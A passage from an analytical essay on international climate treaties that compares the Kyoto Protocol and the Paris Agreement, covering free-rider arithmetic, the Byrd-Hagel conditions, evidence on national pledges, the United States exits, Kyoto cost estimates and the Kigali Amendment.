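| **A does not limit** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A and B both limit their emissions, each gains 2, which is a benefit of 4 from its own limits plus 4 from the other's, minus a cost of 6. If a treaty binds only A, B can free-ride, gaining 4 from A's limits without limiting its own emissions. Joining would reduce B's gain to 2. This applies whether B is rich or poor. If A is Europe, B could be either the United States or China.

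Now suppose A's limit shifts business worth 2 from A to B, and the extra emissions in B reduce the benefit to each country from 4 to 3. A now gets 3 − 6 − 2 = −5 and B gets 3 + 2 = 5. To bring B in, A would have to pay it at least 3, which would leave A with −1, worse than if it had never set a limit. By binding itself first, A has raised the payment B can demand for joining. McConnell made this point without the numbers when he asked what incentive exempt nations would have to negotiate later, once they had an overwhelming competitive advantage.

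The first condition in the Byrd-Hagel resolution avoids this problem. In the example, A would limit its emissions only if B did too. B would then get 2 by joining and 0, instead of 5, by staying out, so it would join.

The offer works less well in a world of many countries. If the numbers stay the same and each limit is worth 4 to every country, two countries that limit their emissions get 8 − 6 = 2 each. Neither will leave, because the other would then stop as well. A third country gets 8 by staying out and only 12 − 6 = 6 by joining, so it stays out, as does every country after it. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reaches a similar result with more realistic assumptions. It finds that a treaty nobody can enforce from outside attracts many members only when it achieves little more than they would have done anyway. A threat to abandon the whole treaty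 unless China joins is hard to believe if the other members would gain by going ahead without China.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed changing the payoffs with a tariff. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he modelled a group of states that limit their emissions and put a tariff on all imports from states that do not. He found that no group making more than minimal cuts would hold together without the tariff, but that a fairly small tariff would hold a large group together. In the example with moving factories, a tariff that cost B more than 3 would be enough.

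The example leaves out the main hope of those who wanted rich states to go first, that their spending would make clean technology cheap. If A's early limit brought B's cost down from 6 to below 3, B would do better to limit its emissions even after gaining A's factories. German solar subsidies worked in roughly this way. But B would then cut emissions because doing so had become cheap, and would hardly need a treaty.

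## The case for pledges from every state, as in the Paris Agreement

Barrett's work suggests that a climate treaty can have many members or strict requirements, but rarely both. Kyoto's negotiators set fairly strict limits for a few dozen states. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement asked every state to write its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement's defenders knew the first pledges would be weak, but hoped that a treaty that included the United States, China and India would grow stronger. There are now almost eleven years of evidence on whether it has.

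### From Copenhagen to Paris

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first limits. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last points of a short accord among themselves. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few other states objected, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

The accord came with two empty tables, one for Annex I states to list their emission targets for 2020 and one for exempt states to list the actions they planned to take. The United States pledged a cut of about 17 per cent from 2005 levels, subject to a law that the Senate never passed. China said it would lower its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, and India offered 20 to 25 per cent. The two groups still had separate tables, but large exempt states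 had now set numerical targets, and each government had chosen its own.

At Durban in December 2011 the parties opened talks on a new deal "applicable to all Parties", to be ready by 2015 and take effect from 2020. The European Union had made such talks a condition of accepting a second round of Kyoto limits. India resisted wording that would commit it in advance to a binding treaty, and in the last hours ministers settled on "an agreed outcome with legal force" as one of three forms the deal could take. The Durban decision did not exempt developing states from new commitments, as the Berlin Mandate had, and did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, though it did not require every state to accept the same duties.

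Two years later, in Warsaw, the parties invited every state to prepare a "contribution". Several drafts had used "commitment", but China, India and their allies thought that word implied the same legal duty for rich and poor states.

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' plans in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Kyoto had listed a limit for the United States but none for China, and each of these two largest emitters had used the other's position as a reason to do less. Their statement added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the old principle of differentiated responsibilities. The other parties adopted that wording in Lima a month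 later, and it was included in the Paris Agreement. More than 180 states had submitted plans by the time the Paris conference ended on 12 December 2015.

### What a party to the Agreement has to do

A state begins by writing its own pledge. The Agreement sets collective goals, to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but has no formula for dividing the work. A state may choose a cut in total emissions, a cut in emissions per unit of economic output, a share of clean power or something else, and it may make part of the pledge conditional on receiving foreign funding.

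Each state in the Paris Agreement must submit a new pledge every five years. Article 4.3 provides that each one "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The drafters used "will" instead of "shall", which lawyers generally read as a strong expectation rather than a duty. A state may revise its pledge at any time to strengthen it, and the text does not explicitly forbid weakening it.

Every party must also file an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track its progress, normally every two years, and outside experts review what it files. Developing states that lack the capacity get some flexibility over scope, detail and timing. This is a large change from Kyoto, which required annual inventories and expert review only from Annex I states. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake, which assesses their collective progress rather than that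 of individual states and is supposed to inform the next round of pledges.

No party has a legal duty to achieve its pledge. Article 4.2 requires each to "prepare, communicate and maintain" contributions that it "intends to achieve", and to pursue measures at home with that aim. A state that pledges to cut emissions by 30 per cent and manages only 10 has still complied if it submitted the pledge, reported honestly and made a real effort. One that does nothing after pledging may breach the duty of diligence set out in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion. A committee looks into missing pledges and reports, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

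### What was left of the two groups

The Paris Agreement refers to developed and developing states without defining either term or using the Kyoto lists, so no annex determines which group South Korea or Singapore belongs to.

Under Article 4.4, developed states should "continue taking the lead" with targets for absolute cuts across their whole economies. Developing states should keep strengthening their efforts and are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time. This resembles a leader-first arrangement, but it sets no date or income level for that move, and none of it is binding.

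The old division is still clearest in finance. Under Article 9.1, developed states "shall" give financial help to developing ones, while Article 9.2 only encourages other states to do so voluntarily. In 2024 the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed states in the lead. India's delegate called the sum far too small. China may contribute but does not have to, even though it is now much richer than when diplomats drew up the lists.

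### "Shall" and "should"

The wording of Article 4.4 almost prevented the Agreement's adoption on the last afternoon of the talks. Under the final draft, developed states "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide targets, while developing states "should" increase their efforts. American lawyers noticed the "shall", and John Kerry, by then secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not join unless it was changed. After a delay, a UN official read out a list of minor corrections to the text, which included replacing "shall" with "should". Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, then gavelled the Agreement through, and Nicaragua complained afterwards.

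The United States had already pledged the kind of target that the sentence described, so it objected only to the legal form. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty. When the Senate approved the 1992 convention, its foreign relations committee recorded its view that a later agreement with binding targets and timetables would also need the Senate's approval. Obama had no prospect of winning the 67 votes required.

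However, a president can join some international agreements without the Senate, particularly those that carry out a treaty it has already approved. Most of the remaining duties under Paris were procedural, such as filing pledges and reports, and the convention already required states to have climate programmes and report on them. Article 9.1 could keep its "shall" because it continues a funding duty in the convention and sets no amount. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), both Obama and Joe Biden relied on the convention, which the Senate had ratified unanimously, to join Paris without a new vote.

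The change weakened the treaty very little. Even with "shall", a rich state would have had to adopt an economy-wide target but not to meet it. In return, the United States and China both joined the Agreement in September 2016, and it entered into force that November, less than a year after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

### Breadth first, strength later

Daniel Bodansky, an American international lawyer, has argued that what a treaty achieves depends on how much it demands, how many states take part and how well they comply. These factors multiply, so a strict treaty with few members can do less than a mild one with many. A 20 per cent cut by states with a quarter of world emissions lowers the world total by 5 per cent, while a 6 per cent cut by states with 95 per cent of emissions lowers it by 5.7 per cent. Bodansky also warned, in *The Legal Character of the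 Paris Agreement* (2016), against treating legal force as the main test of a commitment. Binding targets may deter states from joining or lead them to promise less, and publicity can put pressure on states that miss non-binding ones.

Robert Falkner of the London School of Economics argued in *The Paris Agreement and the New Logic of International Climate Politics* (2016) that no outside body can force a major power into deep cuts. A treaty does better, in his view, to accept this and help domestic supporters of cuts press their governments. Publishing every pledge in one place lets voters, campaigners and other governments compare them and embarrass the laggards. A pledge system also avoids the quarrel over how to divide the burden, which had blocked the talks for years.

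Robert Keohane and David Victor, two American political scientists, were more guarded. *Cooperation and Discord in Global Climate Policy* (2016) describes what states had done so far as shallow coordination, in which each state does roughly what suits it. In deep cooperation, a state takes on real burdens because others do too. Keohane and Victor thought many partial efforts could build the confidence and knowledge needed for deeper deals, but they did not expect the pledges alone to solve the problem.

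All three accounts depend on the pledges getting stronger, as would an AI agreement modelled on Paris. In the arithmetic above, the broad treaty achieves more only if its 6 per cent cut would not have happened without it, and Barrett's result gives a reason to doubt that.

A model in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, supports the opposite order, in which a treaty starts with the states keenest on deep cooperation and admits others later. In the model, this treaty became deeper than one that included every state from the start, because reluctant founding members pull the terms down towards what they will accept. This favours a leader-first limit, provided the keen states matter enough for their early cuts to be worthwhile. In climate policy, the European Union was the keenest large emitter, and the two largest emitters were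 not among the keen states.

Astrid Dannenberg and Barrett tested pledge and review in the laboratory for *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Groups of volunteers played a game in which each person could give up money to avert a shared loss. Groups that could review one another's conduct set higher targets and made larger pledges, but their members gave hardly any more. Students in a laboratory do not face voters or trading partners, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows how pledges can rise without a matching rise in effort.

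### How different Kyoto's limits really were

Governments largely proposed their own limits for Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol, with no outside authority imposing them, and were free to choose their policies for meeting them. In *The "Top-Down" Kyoto Protocol?* (2022), Joanna Depledge, who wrote a drafting history of the Protocol for the UN, says it is a caricature to describe Kyoto as "top-down" and Paris as "bottom-up", as writers often do.

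The figures follow no formula, which supports her claim. States were therefore already free to choose their numbers under Kyoto, before Paris replaced it.

Bargaining did change some of the Kyoto targets, though. The United States accepted a deeper cut than it had first offered, partly because the European Union and Japan were making offers in the same negotiations. Under Paris, a state usually announces its pledge when its own politics allow, and no other state has to agree to it. The larger differences are that Kyoto limited only Annex I states and made the limits binding. The case for Paris therefore rests on including every state and making limits non-binding, and Depledge's correction makes it harder to credit any success to states' freedom to set their own targets.

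### Who has pledged and reported

Participation is the Agreement's clearest success. In November 2024, pledges on behalf of 195 parties covered 95 per cent of world emissions, according to Hindustan Times' *Climate commitments continue to miss key targets of the Paris Agreement*. The states that took part fully in Kyoto's first period produced only about a quarter of world emissions in 2010.

Renewing the pledges has gone less well. New ones, mostly for 2035, were due in February 2025. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) reports that 154 parties, with around 70 per cent of emissions, had filed one by the end of August 2026. The share fell from 95 per cent partly because the United States left the agreement.

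The compliance committee found in July 2026 that 45 states had not submitted a new plan. Twelve of them had ignored its repeated enquiries, so it invited them to its next meeting, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Submitting a pledge is one of the Agreement's few legal requirements, so about a quarter of the parties were in breach of one of their easiest duties. According to WAM, 137 parties, which account for some 85 per cent of world emissions, have filed a progress report.

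### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the Paris goals every year. Its 2026 report, published on 21 October, estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot is no longer possible, so UNEP's benchmark is now a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures.

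| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 2025 levels if states fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut needed for the lowest-overshoot path | 18% | 45% |

The pledges would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035. Even if the conditional pledges were met, emissions that year would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest-overshoot path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C, according to UNEP's summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Warming this century would reach about 2.6°C if the pledges were fully delivered and 2.8°C under current policies.

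The UN climate secretariat estimates a smaller cut, in part because it measures from 2019, when emissions were lower. It projects that emissions would fall 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if rich states pay for the conditional pledges. Scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 per cent, according to CNA's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

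Before the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected emissions to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035, according to allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025). Comparing that forecast with today's pledges overstates the Agreement's success, because states may not keep their pledges, so it is fairer to compare policies. Dawn reports that the world was heading for around 4°C of warming when governments signed the Agreement and is heading for about 2.8°C under current policies.

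It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is due to Paris. Since 2015, renewable power capacity has grown three times faster than expected and solar seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). But solar prices were falling before 2015, helped by the German subsidies. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. Governments may have adopted some of them to meet their pledges, as Falkner hoped, but they could have had other reasons.

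The evidence on "strength later" is discouraging. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) compares the new pledges with the previous ones for 2030. The new targets are lower, as expected for a later year, but the yearly pace of cuts is no faster. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had already concluded that the new pledges "barely moved the needle". According to Mail & Guardian, the gap between what states promise and what their policies would deliver narrowed in the 2026 report largely because UNEP stopped counting the American promise.

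### China, the European Union and India

China has pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035 and to raise the non-fossil share of its energy above 30 per cent. The European Union has pledged to cut its emissions by between 66.25 and 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels by the same year. Hindustan Times' *UN says updated NDCs show progression* (2025) reported both pledges before they were formally filed, and allAfrica lists China and the European Union among those that had submitted by 9 November 2025. In 2022, India pledged to lower its emissions per unit of output by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2030. In October 2025, its government was still waiting for the cabinet to approve its next pledge.

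These promises are hard to compare. The European Union's is measured against a known quantity, its emissions in 1990. China did not say how high its emissions would peak, so a 10 per cent cut would leave 12.6 billion tonnes if they peak at 14 billion, or 13.5 billion if they peak at 15 billion. India's promise covers emissions per unit of output, so its total emissions can still grow. If its economy triples while emissions per unit of output fall by 45 per cent, total emissions rise by 65 per cent (3 × 0.55 = 1.65).

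China's pledge is nonetheless the best evidence for the defenders. It is the country's first target for an absolute cut across the whole economy, the step that Article 4.4 encourages developing states to take. China had offered only a relative target at Copenhagen and, before Paris, a year by which its emissions would peak. The cut is small, and China is free to miss it, but it is in the direction that Keohane and Victor hoped for.

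### The American exits

The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice and has given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention as well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama joins the Paris Agreement |
| 1 June 2017 | Donald Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | Formal notice, on the first day the Agreement allows it |
| 4 November 2020 | First exit takes effect |
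| 20 January 2021 | Biden rejoins, with effect from 19 February |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second exit |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump announces that the United States will leave the 1992 convention |
| 27 January 2026 | Second exit from Paris takes effect |
| 27 February 2026 | Formal notice to leave the convention |
| 27 February 2027 | Exit from the convention due to take effect |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) confirms the date of the second exit from Paris. OKdiario's *Trump abandona la Convención Climática* gives the date on which the United States will leave the convention, and adds that no state has left it before. (OKdiario also places the decision to leave the convention in January 2025. The order of that month was about Paris, and the announcement on the convention came a year later.)

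A president can leave a treaty that a predecessor joined without the Senate. If the negotiators had held out for a treaty that the Senate would approve, leaving might have been more embarrassing, but Senate approval would not have prevented it. The Senate unanimously approved the 1992 convention, and Trump is taking the United States out of that too, without a vote.

A treaty with pledges from every state did not end the complaint about unequal treatment either. The Paris Agreement set no binding limit on US emissions and required every party to make a pledge, but Trump still argued in 2017 that China could go on raising its emissions for thirteen years while America could not. He was comparing the contents of the pledges, which differ as much as the Kyoto limits did. In 2026 Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, gave other reasons for leaving the climate convention and a range of other bodies,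 which AP quotes him calling wasteful, badly run and a threat to American sovereignty. Hagel had also raised sovereignty in 1997, and changing how the burden is divided cannot meet that objection.

The American withdrawal ended Biden's pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. According to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, named the withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions as the two reasons the warming outlook had worsened since 2025.

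No other state followed the United States out of the Agreement, however, and most went on submitting pledges. It was still reasonable to write the treaty to suit American ratification, since the concession was small and helped bring the Agreement into force quickly. But this secured American membership only for as long as the president wanted it, and not an American climate policy, which depends on Congress and on who wins elections. One president made all the exits, so they are weak evidence about treaties in general, but they are strong evidence that careful drafting cannot replace domestic support.

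Leaving the convention may do more lasting damage than leaving the Paris Agreement did. Biden needed only a letter and thirty days to rejoin Paris in 2021. But only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, so after February 2027 a president would have to rejoin the convention first. Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* reports that experts disagree about how hard that would be. Some think a president could rely on the Senate's vote of 1992. Others think the Senate would have to vote again, which would require the two-thirds majority that the word "should" in Article 4.4 made unnecessary for Paris.

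## Whether the exemptions kept the United States out

The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, although it is usually said to have rejected the treaty because China and India were exempt. It voted only on the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and no president ever submitted the treaty for ratification. Bill Clinton's government signed it in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate, and George W. Bush repudiated it in 2001. Both governments cited the exemptions, but the United States probably would have stayed out even if the treaty had also bound China.

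### Signed but never submitted

By September 1997 Clinton's advisers no longer expected the Kyoto conference to put limits on developing states. *Kyoto Redux?* (Wampler 2009) summarises the declassified memos in which they planned their response. Under the plan, industrialised states would agree their own limits at Kyoto, and the conference would open new talks on binding targets for developing states. Clinton would keep the treaty from the Senate until those talks succeeded. He and his vice president, Al Gore, had endorsed the plan by 2 October.

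The Kyoto conference agreed the limits, but the talks had begun earlier. In a Senate speech on 29 January 1998, printed in the Congressional Record, Byrd said the Protocol met neither test in the Byrd-Hagel resolution and had "virtually no chance" of winning two thirds of the votes. He added that Clinton had already indicated he agreed.

On 12 November 1998 Peter Burleigh, the acting ambassador to the United Nations, signed the Protocol. (Wampler mistakenly names Gore as the signatory.) The White House's *Statement By The Press Secretary* (1998) explained that signing did not commit the country to carry out the treaty, and *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing* (1998) also stressed that it "imposes no obligations on the United States". Clinton would not submit the treaty for ratification without "the meaningful participation of key developing countries in efforts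 to address climate ...". This public condition was looser than the advisers' private plan, which had required binding targets. On 11 November Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, had promised a binding target on the same timetable as the rich states, but China and India made no such offer.

Hagel demanded that Clinton send the treaty to the Senate immediately (Los Angeles Times, 1998), presumably expecting to defeat it. Earlier that year, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The Siege of Kyoto*, he had introduced a measure to stop the State Department from spending money on "promoting country participation" in the Protocol. He had complained that developing states were not taking part, yet he was trying to stop American diplomats from persuading them to. At a later Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (*Senate Hearing 106-808*), a speaker complained that the committee still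 had no treaty to consider almost three years after Kyoto.

Bush (2001), in *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators*, opposes the Protocol because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections match the Senate's two tests. The 80 per cent must be a share of people, not of emissions. Bush sent the letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators on 13 March 2001, though Hovi and colleagues, discussed next, date it to February in one place. He also wrote that the 95 to 0 vote for Byrd-Hagel showed "a clear consensus" that the Protocol was unfair and ineffective, which may be one reason so many people think the Senate rejected the Protocol.

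Bush repeated both objections beside the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, on 29 March. edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol* quotes him rejecting any plan "that will harm our economy and hurt American workers".

### Why diplomats agreed a treaty the Senate would refuse

The American delegation accepted a treaty that did not meet the terms the Senate had announced well in advance. This is hard to explain with a theory that the political scientist Robert Putnam published in 1988. Putnam described international talks as two games played at once, in which governments bargain with one another abroad and each must also win approval at home. A country's "win-set" is the range of agreements that its legislature would ratify. A treaty can succeed only if it falls within every country's win-set.

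A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can credibly tell the others that parliament will accept nothing less. But it also makes a government more likely to sign in good faith and then fail to get approval, which Putnam called involuntary defection. The Senate's two-thirds rule tends to make the American win-set small. The theory predicts that negotiators will look ahead and agree only to what every country can ratify.

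Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, tested three explanations for why the country stayed out, each of which drops one of the theory's assumptions. They interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the climate talks or watched them closely: nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans.

| Explanation | Assumption it drops | Support among interviewees |
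|---|---|---|
| Other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing | Negotiators know what each legislature will accept | Considerable, and strongest among Norwegians |
| Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it | Governments judge a treaty only on its own merits | Little, and almost all from Germans |
| The White House had given up on the Senate and wanted credit for signing | Negotiators have no aims of their own | Most, but also the harshest criticism |

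The bluff explanation rests partly on how little Europeans knew about American government. One German recalled a general belief that a determined president could override the Senate. Another said delegates saw Byrd-Hagel as "just another resolution", the kind governments ignore all the time. But other interviewees thought everyone had known the Senate was serious. One American pointed out that at least 67 senators would have had to change sides.

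Some Germans said they could not have gone home with a weak treaty, and that they saw Kyoto as the first step in a longer process that the United States might join later. Most interviewees rejected the idea that Europe had been willing to lose American participation. The Europeans disliked emissions trading but had accepted it because the United States wanted it, and many delegates doubted that the treaty could survive without its largest emitter. Two interviewees thought environmentalists had come up with the argument about long-term benefits mostly after 2001, to make the best of Bush's decision.

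The explanation that blames the White House draws on the last days at Kyoto. American negotiators were holding out for a return to 1990 levels until Gore arrived and told them to be more flexible. A German delegate said the Europeans concluded they could now get a deal on their own terms. Several interviewees complained that Clinton had a large team working on the treaty abroad but made no comparable effort to win support at home. His defenders answered that he and Gore cared about the climate, that a White House task force kept courting industry after Kyoto, and that signing brought Clinton no political benefit. If he had mainly wanted to blame Republicans, he could have sent them the treaty and let them vote it down.

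The interviews are weak evidence about motives. Most took place in 2008, more than ten years after Kyoto, when the interviewees knew that Bush had repudiated the treaty and that Gore had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many were judging their own work or that of their former opponents, and the Germans and Norwegians could only infer what the White House was thinking. Hovi and colleagues describe the balance of opinion but don't report how many interviewees favoured each explanation. They also interviewed nobody from a developing country, so the study has no first-hand account of why China and India refused limits.

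The 1997 memos are better evidence because Clinton's advisers wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. They show that the White House understood the Senate well. They also support a milder version of the charge that it had given up. The White House did not expect to leave Kyoto with a treaty the Senate would ratify, but planned to complete one later. In Putnam's terms, the Senate's win-set did not overlap with that of the developing states, and the administration hoped another round of talks would change that. This was a plan for ratification of a sort, though an optimistic one given how firmly China had refused.

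All three explanations account for why diplomats produced a treaty that the Senate would refuse, but none shows whether senators objected more to the exemptions or to the cost.

### What the limit would have cost

Government economists disagreed widely about the cost. In 1998 Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers published figures as low as $7 billion to $12 billion a year. The same year, the Energy Information Administration's *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* gave a range of $13 billion to $397 billion in 2010, or 0.1 to 4.2 per cent of national output. Bush's environmental adviser later told the Senate that the treaty would have cost up to $400 billion, the figure from the most expensive of the agency's six main scenarios.

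*Climate Change* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains much of the difference. The council reached its low figures by assuming that the United States could buy many of its cuts abroad, while the $397 billion figure was based on the assumption that it made every cut at home. GAO calculated what the council's model implied under different trading rules.

| Where the United States could buy cuts | Cost in 2010 (1992 dollars) | Price per tonne of carbon |
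|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $54–60 billion | $192–200 |
| Annex I states | $23–26 billion | $54–56 |
| Annex I states and key developing states | $12 billion | $23 |
| Certain Annex I states, eastern Europe and key developing states | $7 billion | $14 |

Adding the key developing states to a market of Annex I states would have roughly halved what the United States would pay to meet its limit. China had many old, inefficient plants where cuts were cheap, but a state without a limit could sell only credits from individual projects. Exempting China therefore made the American limit more expensive to meet, so the Senate's two tests were linked. A treaty that bound developing states and let them trade would have come closer to passing both.

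But trading does not account for the whole gap. Even if the United States makes all its cuts at home, the council's model puts the cost at $54 billion to $60 billion, about a seventh of the Energy Information Administration's figure. GAO attributes the rest of the gap mainly to differences between the models. The Energy Information Administration's model counted short-term damage, such as workers losing their jobs when energy prices jumped, while the council's assumed a smooth adjustment. The Administration also expected faster economic growth, and therefore more emissions to cut. Its estimates for 2020, when the economy would have had time to adapt, are much lower, at 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of output.

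In a study partly supported by industry groups, including the oil industry's trade association, Charles River Associates forecast output of $9,401 billion in 2010 instead of $9,607 billion. This 2.1 per cent loss was half what the Energy Information Administration, a government agency, forecast for the same cut in emissions. Senators who feared serious harm therefore did not have to rely on industry's figures.

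### Who would have borne it

The losses would have been concentrated in a few industries. The Energy Information Administration expected coal use in 2010 to be between 18 and 77 per cent lower than without a limit. Between two thirds and three quarters of the carbon cuts would come from electricity generation. Hovi and colleagues note that senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states were generally hostile to putting a price on carbon.

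Binding China would have helped some of these industries much more than others. Steelmakers competed with foreign producers, but a West Virginia miner whose coal went to a power station in Ohio would have lost his job either way, because that power station did not compete with Chinese ones. Since most of the cuts were to come from power stations, much of the opposition would have remained even if the treaty had no exemptions.

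Some American officials thought the objection to the exemptions was mainly a pretext. A State Department paper of July 1997, summarised by the National Security Archive, describes the issue as apparently "a red herring to derail the negotiating process", promoted by industry lobbies that opposed any action on climate. One was the Global Climate Coalition, which the paper links to coal companies and coal-burning utilities. The State Department had an interest in dismissing the objection, but Hagel's attempt to stop American diplomats from recruiting more countries supports the department's suspicion.

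Officials who wanted a treaty also worried about cost. Wampler's memos show Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, suggesting that having no target would be best. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, thought even a return to 1990 levels by 2040 would be "aggressive". Treasury economists told Clinton that reaching that level by 2010 would cost at least three times as much as reaching it by 2040 and make essentially no difference to the climate.

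Bush's letter is the clearest evidence that cost mattered apart from the exemptions. After one paragraph on Kyoto, he announced that he would not limit carbon dioxide from American power stations either, although he had promised to do so in his campaign. That limit would have been a domestic rule with no treaty attached. In explaining this decision, he cited higher electricity prices, energy shortages in California, the importance of coal and gaps in the science, and did not mention China.

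In October 2003 the Senate rejected, by 55 votes to 43, a bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman that would have capped emissions from much of the American economy at their 2000 level, a far weaker target than Kyoto's. The 43 senators supported a limit on the United States even though China had none. Ratifying a treaty would have required 67 votes. Some of the 55 opponents might have supported a cap if China had accepted one, but about 24 of them would have had to switch, and to support a stricter limit than the bill's.

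The exemptions were enough to stop the Senate from approving Kyoto, but the Senate probably would not have approved it without them either.

### Australia and the same exemptions

Every other industrialised state in Annex B faced the same exemptions, and nearly all joined. The European Union, Japan, Canada and New Zealand ratified in 2002, even though their companies also competed with Chinese ones. Australia was the only other large economy to stay out for years.

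Australia had won a limit that let its emissions rise by 8 per cent, and the right to count emissions from forest clearance in its 1990 base year. Because clearance had fallen sharply since then, Australia could burn more coal and oil and stay within its limit. John Howard, the conservative prime minister, still announced on 5 June 2002 that Australia would not ratify. He argued that the treaty would eliminate jobs and damage industry while leaving out the developing states and the United States.

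Howard's government also said that it intended to meet the limit anyway, so the limit cannot have been a great burden. The government was more worried that stricter limits would follow, and that investors would leave Australia, which mined and exported a great deal of coal, for countries with no limit. Bush's decision had made it easier for Australia to stay out, since it would not be the only rich country to do so.

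Labor leader Kevin Rudd won Australia's election in November 2007 and ratified the Protocol on 3 December as one of his first acts. The government had changed, but China and India were still exempt, the United States was still outside the Protocol and Australia's limit was the same. Australia is only a partial guide to the United States, though, because its cabinet can ratify a treaty without the two-thirds Senate vote that the United States requires.

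### The Kigali Amendment

The Senate has since approved a treaty with more lenient terms for developing states. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Every group of states has a schedule, but the schedules for developing states start later.

| Group | First limit | Final cut from baseline |
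|---|---|---|
| United States and most other developed states | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing states | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India and some other hot or oil-producing states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Senators added a declaration that China is not a developing country and that international bodies should not treat it as one. They also required the secretary of state to propose removing China from the Protocol's list of developing countries. The United States could ratify without waiting for the other parties to agree to the removal, so China kept its later dates for cutting hydrofluorocarbons.

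This is a leader-first limit, and it comes close to the modest, scheduled commitments that Byrd asked of developing states in 1997. The Senate accepted a lag of five years for China and nine for India. The declaration shows that China's status still annoyed senators of both parties, but 69 senators voted for a treaty they otherwise wanted.

The United States had good reasons to ratify. American chemical companies had developed substitutes for the old gases and hoped to sell them worldwide, and the main manufacturers' associations lobbied for ratification. Congress had already ordered a similar reduction in a December 2020 law, so joining added little domestic cost. Staying out would have been expensive, because parties must stop trading in these gases with non-parties from 2033.

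Kigali therefore differed from Kyoto in both of the ways that mattered to the Senate, because it set dates for every country and was cheap for the United States. The vote shows that senators will accept later dates for China when American industry expects to gain from the treaty, but a single vote cannot show which of the two differences mattered more.

### How Russia gained a veto

After the United States refused to ratify the Protocol, it could take effect only if enough other governments did. It needed 55 ratifications, including Annex I states that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Kyoto conference fixed each state's share in a table attached to its report. Some interviewees told Hovi and colleagues that the emissions threshold was meant to let the treaty survive without the United States, and the treaty did survive, though only narrowly.

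| Party | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide, 1990 |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Poland | 3.0% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| Others | about 5% |

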